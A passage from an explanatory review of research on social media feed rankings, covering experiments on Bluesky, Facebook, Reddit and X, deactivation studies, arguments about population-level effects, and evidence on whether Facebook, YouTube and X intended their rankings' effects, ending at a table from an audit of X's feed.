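Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed amplified moral outrage and politics the most. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* puts the increase at roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) gives 57.3% for political posts after the election, so the 80% figure probably refers to moral outrage. The diversified feed contained less toxic, moralising and political content than the engagement feed. Kellogg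 Insight's claim that it did this without moderating content is misleading, because one of the feed's rules moved toxic political posts down.

Because the researchers had built the engagement ranking, they could also see which part of it brought in the toxic posts. Posts from outside a user's network, chosen because they were popular across Bluesky, were consistently more toxic than posts from accounts the user followed. At the peak, 15.8% of the outside posts were toxic, compared with 10.0% of posts from followed accounts. On Bluesky, popularity seems to have been a bigger problem than personalisation, which critics often blame for toxic feeds.

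### Beliefs about what other people accept

Before the election, people in Brady and colleagues' study who had the engagement feed estimated the share of toxic political content on Bluesky to be 3.75 percentage points lower than people with the chronological feed did. The researchers had expected the engagement feed to make such content seem more common than it was. After the election, the two groups' estimates did not differ significantly.

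People with the engagement feed also thought other users found toxic posts less acceptable, by about 5 points on a 100-point scale, and found such posts about 4 points less acceptable themselves. The researchers compared what people thought others accepted with what participants said they accepted, and found that the engagement feed led people to underestimate other users' tolerance. Northwestern University quotes Brady as saying the reverse, that users underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts, but the study's figures don't support that. In Kellogg Insight, he suggests that toxic posts attract angry objections, which lead readers to conclude that the community disapproves.

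The diversified feed made these beliefs more accurate by raising users' estimates of how accepting others were of toxic posts. Before the election, their estimates were 3.4 points higher than the engagement group's. They were also nearly 4 points more accepting of such posts themselves. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether accurate beliefs about other people matter more than a strong norm against abuse.

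As the researchers had expected, people with the engagement feed thought the two parties disliked each other more, especially after the election.

None of this measurably changed what people liked, shared or posted. In reply to a referee, Brady and colleagues calculated that, for most kinds of content, the experiment could have missed falls in engagement of up to about 50% to 70%, or rises of up to about 100% to 175%. People logged in about equally often with all three feeds. After the election, those with the diversified feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement feed did.

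The researchers included only the 1,475 people who remained active enough. They filled in missing answers with the average for the person's group, which can make differences between groups look more certain than they are. They reached the same conclusions when they repeated their analyses with looser inclusion rules.

### Five rankings on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* is the largest of these experiments. Jonathan Stray of the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues held a competition for new rankings, chose three winners and added two of their own. They used a browser extension to test all five on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. The analysis covers 9,386 people, including a control group. The table shows the effect of each ranking on an index of affective polarization, which combines how warmly people feel towards each party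 with how comfortable they are having friends in it.

| Ranking | What it changed | Effect on polarization |
|---|---|---:|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Lower, not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and moral outrage | −0.042 s.d. |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of liberals or conservatives | Lower, not significant |
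| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | Lower, not significant |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 credible news sources on topics that suited the user | −0.044 s.d. |

Across all five, the average effect was −0.027 s.d., enough to move a person in the middle of the population past about 1% of it. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100. The researchers describe this as similar to the 2.1 points that Piccardi and colleagues found, but that study measured only warmth towards the other party. In the larger experiment, some of the narrowing came from people cooling towards their own party.

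This small effect is more likely to be real than a fluke, because all five rankings moved polarization in the same direction and the result fits what Piccardi and colleagues found on X. It could still be a fluke, since the researchers had registered ten main outcomes in advance. If the rankings had changed none of them, and the outcomes were unrelated, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one result being statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold.

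It is harder to tell which ranking worked best. Moving bridging posts up and toxic posts down had a significant effect, while only moving bridging posts up did not. This suggests that demoting toxic posts mattered more, but the difference between the two rankings was not itself significant. The researchers also changed the rules of Diverse Approval several times while it was running, so its result can't be attributed to one fixed design.

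The experiment found no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other party or support for political violence. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. By the final survey in January, most people had used the new rankings for three to four months rather than the full six. Only 3,739 of the 17,095 people who installed the extension answered that survey, though the dropout rate did not differ noticeably between the groups.

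The effect on polarization is also smaller than the 5.4-point average that the researchers cite from a review of other attempts to reduce it. Most of those attempts were single sessions, whose effects may fade, while a platform could use a new ranking indefinitely.

People spent about 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. The increase on X suggests that its ranking could be less polarizing without driving people away, although one might expect a company that ranks by engagement to have already found the feed that keeps people longest. However, the extension measured time only on computers, so it may have missed a drop in X use on phones.

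The new rankings made people's experience of the platforms slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations on an index of survey questions such as whether they had learned something useful or seen something bad for the world. Most of the decline came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. The researchers suggest that bad news is unpleasant and that the added posts may have displaced ones people valued. One of the two rankings that clearly reduced polarization also made the platforms less pleasant to use.

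### Ranking for accurate beliefs

A calmer feed may still leave people misinformed. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* (2026) describes an experiment in which the psychologist Jason Burton and his colleagues tested whether a ranking can also make beliefs more accurate. First, 500 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, voted on 72 short posts about six topics, including religion, social media regulation and forecasts about society. Another 1,000 people then stated their beliefs on the same topics before and after reading three posts on each.

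One of five rules determined which posts each person saw. The rules selected random posts, the posts with the most reactions of any kind, posts popular with the person's own political side, posts popular with both sides, or posts that the researchers expected to make the group's beliefs more accurate.

Posts popular with a person's own side led to the most polarized and least accurate beliefs, yet people rated those posts as more insightful. Posts popular with both sides brought liberals and conservatives closer on some topics. Selecting posts by a rule designed for accuracy produced more accurate beliefs than selecting them at random or by engagement.

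In this experiment, asking people whether a post was insightful would have favoured the least accurate feed. Platforms should therefore be wary of relying on user satisfaction, even though it sounds like a better test than clicks. Ranking for accuracy is also difficult, because the platform needs some way of knowing what is true. It can check a forecast by waiting for the outcome, but many political questions have no agreed answer to check against.

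The University of Copenhagen reports the direction of these effects but not their size. Reading three posts in one sitting is also very different from using a feed for months.

### Giving users the controls

These rankings all reflect researchers' ideas of a good feed. Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2024) instead let users decide in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (A different Liu led the experiments with an imitation of YouTube.) In late 2021, the researchers recruited 102 Americans to use a news recommender with 35,000 political articles, each rated from −2 (extreme liberal) to +2 (extreme conservative).

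Half of the participants could only vote articles up or down. The other half could also see what the system had inferred about their interests and politics, and correct it with sliders for 11 topics. The system scored each article as:

s = λr + (1 − λ)(T + P)/2

Here r is the predicted chance that the user will vote for the article, based on past votes. T measures how well the article's topics match the user's topic sliders, and P measures how well its politics match their political sliders. λ sets how much past votes count compared with the sliders. Moving a slider therefore changes the recommendations at once, while voting changes them gradually.

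People who started with extreme articles tended to use the sliders to get milder ones, but people who started with mild articles were somewhat more likely to move towards the extremes. Both groups ended up with less politically varied news than they had started with. Among people whose articles were moderately varied at the start, variety fell less for those with sliders than for those who could only vote.

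A feed can become more moderate and narrower at the same time. Suppose someone's first four articles are rated −2, −2, 0 and +1. If they move the sliders to the centre and then get four articles rated 0, they lose the two extreme articles but also the only conservative one, rated +1. Liu and colleagues found that the sliders made people more aware of the lack of variety in their recommendations, but not everyone who saw a filter bubble wanted to leave it. Each group had only 51 people, so the differences between particular kinds of user are tentative.

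Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested rankings by personal values on X and showed how much a feed's order can change when users set the priorities. Neither study shows what millions of people would do with such controls, and many would probably leave the default settings alone.

### Effects the designers did not intend

Random assignment gave the groups in the experiments similar tastes, so when one group became warmer towards the opposing political party, the ranking must have been the cause. People sometimes defend a ranking by saying that it only gives users what they want, but these results show that this can't be the whole explanation.

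That conclusion doesn't depend on what the designer wanted. Add News, for example, was designed to improve people's knowledge of the news. It had no measurable effect on that knowledge, but it reduced polarization at least as much as any of the four rankings designed to do so.

Brady and colleagues had a similar surprise when their diversified feed, which was meant to promote constructive posts, showed slightly fewer of them than the engagement feed. They found two likely reasons. People who post very often write more constructive posts than others, as well as more toxic ones, so moving them down removed some of both. About 10% of constructive posts also expressed moral outrage, which the engagement feed strongly amplified. Researchers who write every rule themselves can get the opposite of what they intended, so a company whose ranking is trained on billions of clicks can too.

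Evidence that a new ranking reduces polarization does not show that the old one caused it, just as aspirin relieving a headache does not show that a lack of aspirin caused the headache. Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile posts got no more engagement than other political posts, but that political posts got more than non-political ones. Ranking by engagement may therefore spread hostility mainly by spreading politics in general.

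### What could change on a whole platform

The extension experiments reached only people who use social media on a computer, while most people mainly use their phones. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* recruited people who did at least 30% of their social media browsing on a desktop, so many of them still saw the ordinary ranking elsewhere. That probably made the effects look smaller than they would be if a platform changed everyone's feed.

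Participants were also volunteers, usually paid, who had to be willing to let strangers record what they saw. Piccardi and colleagues excluded people whose feeds were less than 5% political, about a quarter of those they screened. Their results therefore don't apply to people who see almost no politics, for whom moving hostile posts would change very little.

Creators had no reason to adapt in any of these experiments, because a few thousand readers with a different ranking would hardly affect anyone's reach. If a platform gave the new ranking to everyone, creators would notice, and Stray and colleagues expect the effect to strengthen as politicians and journalists learn that constructive posts reach more people. But creators could also learn to rank higher without becoming any less hostile, for example by adding a reasoned paragraph to an angry attack. The Bluesky posts that counted as both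 constructive and outraged suggest this would not be difficult.

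## From small individual effects to effects on a whole population

The experiments with redesigned rankings changed the feeds of a few thousand people, while almost everyone else on the platforms kept the old ranking. When a company changes its ranking, it usually does so for everybody. Most people who worry about feeds want to know how a society with feeds differs from the same society without them, and an experiment on some of its members doesn't measure that directly.

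### Why changing some feeds differs from changing all of them

Suppose a ranking makes each user 2 points more hostile on a 100-point scale through the posts it shows them, and another 2 points more hostile if all their friends have it too, because hostile friends say hostile things. If researchers give the ranking to a random half of users, about half of everyone's friends will have it, which makes everyone 1 point more hostile. Users with the ranking end up 3 points more hostile and users without it 1 point, so the measured difference is 2 points, even though giving the ranking to everyone would raise hostility by 4. The measured difference would still be 2 if a tenth or nine tenths of users got the ranking, because both groups would have the same mix of friends.

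Statisticians call this interference, and it can also make an effect look too large. For example, a feed might move its users 3 points to the right, while their posts annoy their friends, who move up to 1 point to the left in reaction. An experiment would measure a 3-point shift, but giving everyone the feed could produce a shift of as little as 2 points.

People can also affect strangers through the ranking. *Influencing recommendation algorithms to reduce the spread of unreliable news* describes how one reader's clicks, comments and votes on Reddit change how prominently others see an article. If the people in one group stop voting for false articles, the comparison group will see fewer of them too, so the difference between the groups will understate the effect of the change.

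Researchers can reduce the problem by assigning whole communities to one feed or the other, so that most of a person's friends get the same feed. Kalra originally planned her Indian experiment this way. The design requires far more users, and it works badly for people whose online friends live all over the world.

An experiment on a few thousand readers also leaves out how creators and newspapers would respond if the ranking changed for everyone. They might produce more of what the new ranking rewards, in which case the experiment understates its influence. They might also learn to game a better ranking, which would then do less good than the experiment suggested.

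Experiments usually underestimate an effect when people have already been exposed to its cause. The X experiment suggests that algorithmic ranking can shape a person's views and the accounts they follow. After years of this, the person may not change much when the ranking stops. But a short experiment can also overstate the lasting effect if it ends before people adjust. For example, someone who loses their main source of news may know less for a month and then subscribe to a newspaper.

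### What a shift of 0.05 standard deviations adds up to

Even if an experiment's estimate were exactly right for a whole population, it would be hard to say whether an effect of 0.05 s.d. is large. One way to judge is to count how many people it moves past some threshold. The table assumes that an attitude follows a bell curve and that everybody moves by 0.05 s.d. in the same direction.

| Line | Beyond it before | Beyond it after | Extra people per 100 million |
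|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The old average | 50.0% | 52.0% | 2.0 million |
| 1 s.d. above it | 15.9% | 17.1% | 1.2 million |
| 2 s.d. above it | 2.3% | 2.6% | 280,000 |
| 3 s.d. above it | 0.13% | 0.16% | 24,000 |

If views are normally distributed and everyone's shift by 0.05 standard deviations (s.d.) in the same direction, more people cross a threshold near the middle, where a close election is decided, than one further out. But the groups further out grow by a larger percentage, about 12% for the group beyond 2 s.d. and about 18% for the group beyond 3 s.d.

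The 280,000 people per 100 million in the third row were already within 0.05 s.d. of the line and are now just past it. Calling them "new extremists" would exaggerate how much each of them has changed.

The assumption that everyone moves equally matters even more. If the average rises because moderates move slightly while people near the line stay where they are, nobody new crosses the line. If 5% of people, spread evenly across the curve, move up by a whole standard deviation and the rest don't move, the average also rises by 0.05 s.d., but about 680,000 more people per 100 million end up beyond the line. People can also move without changing the average. If a feed pushed everyone 5% further from the middle, in whichever direction they already leaned, the average would stay the same, but about 1.1 million more people per 100 million would be more than 2 s.d. from it.

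Public health advertising shows both the appeal and the limits of multiplying a small average effect by a large population. Athey, Grabarz and colleagues (2022), in *The Effectiveness of Digital Interventions on COVID-19 Attitudes and Beliefs*, combined 819 randomised experiments on Facebook and Instagram advertisements that encouraged vaccination. The advertisements cost about $40 million, reached 2.1 billion people and raised the share of favourable survey answers by 0.55 percentage points, from a baseline of 55.7%. If the same effect held for everyone reached, more than 11 million additional people would have answered favourably, at an apparently low cost of under $4 each.

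But some of the people persuaded to answer favourably may not have got vaccinated, and some may have changed their minds back a month later. The average also combines campaigns in 15 languages, so it may be wrong for any particular country. Where opponents of vaccination are also posting, the two sides' effects may partly cancel out.

### Multiplying exposure by persuasion

In a 2024 study in *Science*, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand multiplied each link's exposure by its persuasive influence to estimate how much links on Facebook reduced Americans' willingness to get a COVID-19 vaccine. According to CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*, they define impact as the combination of the two, so a link that nobody sees has no impact, however persuasive it is.

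VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* describes two online experiments in which researchers measured persuasion. In one, 8,603 Americans saw either a neutral post or one of 40 pieces of vaccine misinformation that fact-checkers had debunked. Participants said before and after how willing they were to get vaccinated, and a single piece of misinformation lowered their willingness by 1.5 percentage points on average. In the other, 10,122 people did the same with 90 widely shared articles. A separate group rated the headlines for qualities such as surprise, plausibility and how strongly they suggested that the vaccine was bad for people's health. Only the last of these consistently predicted a headline's effect. Once the researchers allowed for it, whether the headline was false made no significant difference.

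From these results, the researchers predicted the effect of all 13,206 vaccine links that were popular on Facebook in the first three months of 2021. They then combined the predictions with Facebook's records of how many people saw each link. In simplified form:

I = Σ(v·e) / N

Here v is the number of views a link received, e is the predicted change in willingness per view, and N is the number of American Facebook users, about 233 million. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation received 8.7 million views, or 0.037 per user. At 1.5 points per view, that is 0.056 points per user, close to the study's estimate of 0.05.

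Links that cast doubt on the vaccine but that fact-checkers had not flagged lowered willingness to be vaccinated by an estimated 2.28 points per user, 46 times as much as flagged links did. Each view did less harm, but people saw the unflagged links far more often. *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (MIT Sloan, 2024) reports that a single article, about a doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination, received 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined. The *Chicago Tribune* article said the cause of death was uncertain, but most people who saw the headline probably never clicked on it.

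A fall of 2.3 percentage points among 233 million users is about 5.4 million people. Allen, Watts and Rand estimate that about 3 million more Americans would have got vaccinated without these links. Their figure is lower, presumably because many people who intend to get a vaccine never do.

Several assumptions could make the 3 million too high. People in a survey look at the headline in front of them, while people on Facebook may scroll past it. The multiplication is accurate only if the tenth alarming headline is as persuasive as the first and the effect lasts until the person decides about the vaccine. Readers might have seen the same stories on television anyway. The estimate also counts only the links that discouraged vaccination, so it isn't the net effect of all the vaccine news on Facebook. On the other hand, the data left out videos, photos and text posts without links. The researchers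 call their figure a lower bound for this reason, but that would be right only if their other assumptions held.

The comparison between flagged and unflagged links is more reliable than the total, since most of these errors would affect both groups. Allen's doctoral thesis, *Essays on Understanding and Combating Misinformation at Scale* (2024), describes the influential unflagged content as factually accurate. To reduce this harm, a platform would therefore have to limit true reports from ordinary newspapers, which is much harder to justify than removing hoaxes.

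The study doesn't isolate the effect of ranking. Someone may have seen the *Tribune* headline because a friend shared it, because they followed the newspaper or because the algorithm picked it. Facebook also moved flagged links down the feed, which may be one reason so few people saw them. If so, the effect of flagged misinformation was tiny partly because ranking prevented some of the harm.

### Paying people to leave Facebook

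Another approach is to take people off a platform entirely and see what changes. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) did this in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, which was part of the same collaboration with Meta that produced the experiments with chronological feeds. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. A random 27% received $150 for staying off it for the six weeks before the election. The others received $25 for staying off for one week, so the experiment measures the effect of five more weeks away.

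The table shows what leaving Facebook did, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Effect | Statistically significant |
|---|---:|---|
| Political participation | −0.167 | Yes |
| Knowledge of recent news | −0.098 | Yes |
| Telling true statements from misinformation | +0.042 | No |
| Affective polarization | −0.031 | No |

Participation fell mainly because people posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions, which is unsurprising because they had left the platform where they did these things. Neither turnout nor polarization on issues changed measurably, and the researchers could rule out effects on issue polarization of more than 0.04 standard deviations. Leaving Instagram also reduced participation but had no other significant effect on the main outcomes.

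Allcott and Gentzkow had found a larger effect in a smaller and shorter experiment, with 2,897 participants, before the 2018 midterm elections. Leaving Facebook reduced polarization on issues by 0.10 standard deviations. It also reduced affective polarization by 0.06 standard deviations, though this was not significant. Allcott and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because people in 2020 were hearing so much about the presidential election elsewhere that Facebook made less difference, or because the two surveys asked about different issues.

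Effects may also have cancelled out in 2020. Leaving Facebook increased polarization on issues among strong Democrats and reduced it, though not significantly, among strong Republicans. That would happen if both groups had moved slightly towards Democratic positions.

The estimated effect on voting was in the same direction. People who left Facebook reported fewer votes for Trump, a difference of 1.16 percentage points of the two-party vote. An effect that size could decide a close election, but the estimate narrowly missed the study's threshold for statistical significance. People's opinion of Trump also changed very little, and from that change the researchers would have expected an effect on votes about a third as large.

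Applying that figure to the whole country would be a mistake. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users, and about one in 500 ended up in the main sample. The sample excludes anyone who wouldn't give up Facebook for $150, and Facebook may influence those people most. Allcott and colleagues also warn that if many people left Facebook at once, news organisations might change what they covered.

Deactivation studies are even weaker evidence about ranking, because leaving Facebook removes the algorithm along with friends' posts, groups, advertisements and about 43 minutes of daily use. Users spent roughly a quarter of that time on Instagram, other social apps and news apps, several of which have their own algorithms. Ranking could therefore matter even where leaving Facebook made no difference.

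### Places that got Facebook or mobile internet first

Researchers can study a technology's effects on whole communities when it arrives in some places before others. Facebook opened to American colleges one after another from 2004. The economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that already had Facebook with changes at colleges that did not yet have it, and found that mental health got worse after Facebook arrived. Because many students at a college joined at around the same time, this comparison includes their effects on each other, most of which a deactivation experiment leaves out.

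Ranking can't explain much of that result, however, because Facebook had no News Feed until September 2006. Students visited one another's profiles, and the researchers think the students became unhappy because they compared themselves with their peers.

Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya used the spread of 3G mobile networks in a similar way. They found that approval of governments fell as mobile internet became available, but only where governments did not censor it. Approval fell partly because people learned about real corruption. People with 3G can use news sites and private messages as well as feeds, so this is evidence about access to information in general.

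Both studies also depend on the assumption that places with early and late access would otherwise have changed in the same way. But a city that gets fast mobile internet may also be gaining new industries and residents. To learn about ranking from a rollout, researchers would need a platform to introduce a new algorithm in some places before others while keeping the rest of the service unchanged.

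### The case for large collective effects

The biologist Joseph Bak-Coleman and 16 colleagues argue in *Stewardship of global collective behavior* (2021) that adding up individual effects misses the main danger. *Study of Social Media, Collective Behavior Should be a 'Crisis Discipline'* (Hendrix, 2021) gives their reasons. People evolved to make decisions in small groups, and technology has made those groups about 100 million times larger. Size alone can change how well a group makes decisions or cooperates. Information also used to travel slowly and lose detail on the way, which may have been useful. In schools of fish, noise and decay in the signals stop false alarms from spreading. Algorithms that companies design for profit also now do much of people's searching for information.

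The University of Washington's *Communication technology study of collective behavior must be crisis discipline researchers argue* (2021) describes a paper whose central claim is that complex systems can absorb pressure for a while and then change suddenly, often irreversibly.

A simple model of a rumour shows how this could happen. If each person who hears it passes it on to R new people on average, and R is below 1, the rumour reaches 1/(1 − R) people before it dies out. That is 10 people when R is 0.9 and 100 when R is 0.99. If R is above 1, the rumour can keep spreading until it runs out of people who haven't heard it. A ranking that made everyone share 10% more could raise R from 0.9 to 0.99 and multiply the rumour's audience by ten. An experiment that gave this ranking to one user in a thousand would find only that those users shared 10% more, because nearly everyone they passed the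 rumour to would still be sharing at the old rate.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues don't show that real societies are close to such a threshold. Much of their argument rests on analogies with animals and ecosystems. They acknowledge that little is known about these effects, and see this as a reason for urgency. They want the study of collective behaviour to become a "crisis discipline" like conservation biology, in which researchers have to act before they fully understand the system.

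Cheong and Jones, critics of Bak-Coleman and Bergstrom, shared their diagnosis but wanted immediate action to make social networks smaller. *Reply to Cheong and Jones* (Bak-Coleman and Bergstrom, 2021) argues that nobody knows how to do this safely, and that a hasty restructuring could itself set off the cascading failures it was meant to prevent. This is consistent, because if small changes can have enormous effects in unknown directions, a well-meant reform of the ranking is risky too. But it leaves their argument with few practical consequences beyond more research.

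### The sceptical case

Sceptics point out that a small minority accounts for much of the worst content. *Reviewing New Science on Social Media, Misinformation, and Partisan Assortment* (Iyer, 2024) describes a study of 664,391 registered American voters on Twitter during the 2020 election. In that study, 2,107 people, or 0.3% of the group, shared 80% of the fake news it posted. Few of these "supersharers" seemed to be bots, and most appeared to retweet by hand. Audiences can also be concentrated, as with the extremist YouTube channels that Chen, Nyhan and colleagues studied. Multiplying an average effect by the whole population makes little sense for material that most people never see.

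Concentrated sharing doesn't guarantee a small audience, though. About a fifth of the heaviest consumers of fake news in the study followed a supersharer, and journalists or politicians can repeat a story to people who never use Twitter. Even a small audience can do serious damage if some of its members turn to violence. The *Tribune* headline reached more than a fifth of American Facebook users, so the argument from concentration applies to hoaxes and extremism but not to everything that misleads people.

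Sceptics also argue that larger causes lie elsewhere. Affective polarization in the United States has grown by an average of 0.021 s.d. a year since 1978, according to an estimate that Allcott and colleagues cite. Facebook launched in 2004, so it can't have started the trend, although it could have contributed later. Allcott and colleagues' own estimate for the effect of five weeks of Facebook use is 0.031 s.d., or about a year and a half of that growth. This estimate was not statistically significant, so there may be no effect. If there is one, it might occur only once or accumulate slowly.

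*Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* adds that social media companies benefit from the belief that their algorithms are all-powerful, because the companies sell advertisers the power to influence people. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica similarly wanted its customers to believe it could sway undecided voters. On this view, blaming the algorithm draws attention away from the social conflicts that give angry posts their audience. The paper still holds companies responsible for assessing how their platforms may affect society.

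Bak-Coleman and colleagues can accept that a month without Facebook barely changes a person, because they expect the danger to come from how people interact. Sceptics can agree that interactions matter and still ask for evidence that they turn small effects into large ones. Platforms could help settle this by randomising the order in which cities or countries get a new ranking and tracking opinions there for several years. Effects much larger than those in experiments on scattered individuals would support Bak-Coleman and colleagues, while effects of about the same size would favour the sceptics.

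## Whether companies intended the effects

An experiment can show that a ranking makes people angrier without showing whether anyone at the company wanted that. The company may have intended the anger, or it may have foreseen it and gone ahead to get something else, such as more comments. It may have discovered the anger later and left the ranking alone, or it may never have known. The table lists the kind of evidence that would point to each possibility.

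| Situation | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The effect was the aim | An instruction to produce it, code with no other plausible use, or a change soon after somebody powerful asked for one |
| The company foresaw the effect and accepted it | Warnings or test results from before the launch, and a decision to launch anyway |
| The company discovered the effect later and left it in place | Internal research from after the launch, and records of fixes that managers turned down |
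| Nobody at the company knew | No sign of the effect in a full set of internal records |

Whether a company intended an effect can change over time. If it learns in June that its ranking spreads insults, it can't claim ignorance when it updates the ranking in December and keeps the same weights. People in the same company also know different things, and a data scientist may have measured an effect that the chief executive never heard about.

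Companies can be unaware of effects that their users can see. In his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan recalls complaints from Netflix users who thought the service was choosing film thumbnails by race. Black viewers, for example, got a thumbnail showing two minor characters who were Black. Netflix replied that it didn't ask customers about their race. Both sides could have been right, because software that learns from viewing histories can treat Black and white viewers differently without any record of their race.

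Companies can also miss effects because of how they test. They usually try a change on a random group of users and check whether those people open the app as often as everyone else. Such tests rarely run for months. In one that ran for a year, Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but eventually lowered it. Counting how often people open an app does not measure harm to public debate, so a company may truthfully report that its tests found no problem.

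### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook announced that it would rank its feed by what it called "meaningful social interactions". The stated goal was to show people more from friends and family and less from media companies and brands. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wrote that he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former product manager, leaked a large collection of internal documents, and *The Wall Street Journal* found a more self-interested motive in them. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen during 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

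The two motives are compatible, and the formula fits both. It counted a reshare 30 times as much as a like, which favoured posts that were likely to spread. It also raised the scores of posts by people close to the user. Narayanan sees this as an attempt to favour friends even if that somewhat reduced short-term engagement, because software built only for engagement could have learned from the data whose posts to show.

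By 2019, Facebook had realised that viral posts were much more likely than others to contain misinformation and other harmful material. According to the *Journal*, an internal report that year also described complaints from European political parties that the new ranking rewarded attacks. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the negative share of its posts from 50% to 80%. Parties have an interest in blaming Facebook for their own attacks, so the figure is weak evidence of the ranking's effect. The complaints are much better evidence that Facebook knew politicians thought they had to be nastier to be seen, because they appeared in the company's own report.

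*The Washington Post* reported from the leaked documents that Facebook began counting each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes in 2017. In 2019, Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. The company cut the weight of the angry face in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. People then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and used Facebook just as much as before.

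Facebook also cut the weight of a reshare to 1.5 in 2020, but it kept a high weight for comments. Narayanan suspects that the high comment weight backfired too, because posting something divisive is a reliable way to get comments. A former social media producer at Fox News has described posting divisive material for this purpose. Confirming Narayanan's suspicion would take more internal documents, because few of the leaked ones date from after the first half of 2020.

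Facebook was less willing to accept fixes that reduced engagement. In spring 2020, it stopped favouring political and health posts that its software predicted would travel through long chains of reshares. According to an internal memo quoted by the *Journal*, Zuckerberg didn't want to extend the change to other subjects if it meant a material loss of meaningful social interactions. In early 2021, Facebook used surveys of its users to train a model to identify posts that were "bad for the world". Demoting these posts reduced the amount of objectionable content people saw, but they also opened the app less often, so Facebook adopted a weaker version.

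Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone told the *Journal* that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that partisan divisions had been growing long before Facebook existed. They had been in the United States, but a ranking change can still deepen existing divisions. Nick Clegg, then the company's vice-president for global affairs, accused the newspaper of attributing "egregiously false motives" to Facebook's leaders and employees.

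Clegg's point about 2018 is reasonable, because none of this evidence suggests that anyone intended to make people angry. By 2019, though, Facebook knew about much of the harm and fixed only some of it. Its use of the weaker "bad for the world" model is a fairly clear case of foreseeing an effect and accepting it. The record is incomplete because Haugen chose which documents to copy, and a researcher's memo doesn't prove that executives agreed with it.

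Narayanan thinks Facebook's engineers had left themselves little control over what spread. They wanted to treat all permitted content neutrally, and they trusted that they could learn what users wanted from the data. Facebook even used a survey to decide what was bad for the world. Engineers who work this way don't set out to promote outrage, but by choosing not to have a view about what should do well, they give an advantage to whoever is best at getting reactions.

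### YouTube's watch time and borderline videos

YouTube wanted people to watch more. In 2012, the year it replaced clicks with watch time as the main measure guiding its recommendations, it set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day, which it reached in 2016. A video arguing that the earth is flat counted as much toward that goal as a cooking lesson that people watched for the same amount of time.

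In January 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules, which it called "borderline", and fewer that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were phony miracle cures, claims that the earth is flat and blatantly false claims about the attacks of 11 September 2001. YouTube said the change would affect less than 1% of the videos on the site. That figure doesn't measure how much people watched those videos, and a small number of videos can attract a large audience.

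A few months later, Bloomberg reported that employees had been raising concerns about such videos for years, and that executives had rejected proposals to recommend fewer of them because they didn't want to lose engagement. YouTube disputed that it put engagement above everything else. If Bloomberg's sources were right, the company had known about the effect well before 2019 and left it in place. But the report relied mainly on interviews with current and former staff, and the public has no archive of YouTube documents like Haugen's to check it against.

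Cristos Goodrow, a senior YouTube engineer, wrote in a 2021 company blog post that when YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. Executives who believed that bad videos were good for business may therefore have been wrong. If so, the delay is harder to excuse, because the fix would have cost YouTube little or nothing. A kinder explanation for the delay is that software can recognise a lurid video more easily than a false one.

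YouTube says its 2019 changes cut viewing of borderline and harmful videos by at least half. If so, the company had more control over its recommendations than descriptions of its algorithm as unpredictable suggest. It still can't be held responsible for effects it had no way of noticing, but since 2019 it has partly chosen how many flat-earth videos to recommend.

### The rightward tilt of X's feed

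X is harder to judge because its owner has strong political views and its feed favours his side. Gauthier and colleagues found in a 2023 experiment that the algorithm amplified conservative posts much more than liberal ones. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar tilt between 5 and 28 November 2024, just after Donald Trump won the presidential election.

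Researchers created 1,120 accounts and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, operate them. Each account had one of 14 personas, which combined traits such as age, race and education with one of nine political types defined by the Pew Research Center. The accounts browsed X eight times a day for about ten minutes, four times on the algorithmic feed and four times on the chronological one. For each post, the model chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it, according to the account's persona. These accounts could react to a post's content, whereas most older sock puppets follow a script.

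The table shows how much more or less often each kind of post appeared in the algorithmic feed than in the same account's chronological feed.

| Kind of post | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right-leaning | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | −1.4% (not significant) | −17.0% |
| Political | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Polarizing | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| Toxic | +80.3% | −4.0% (not significant) |

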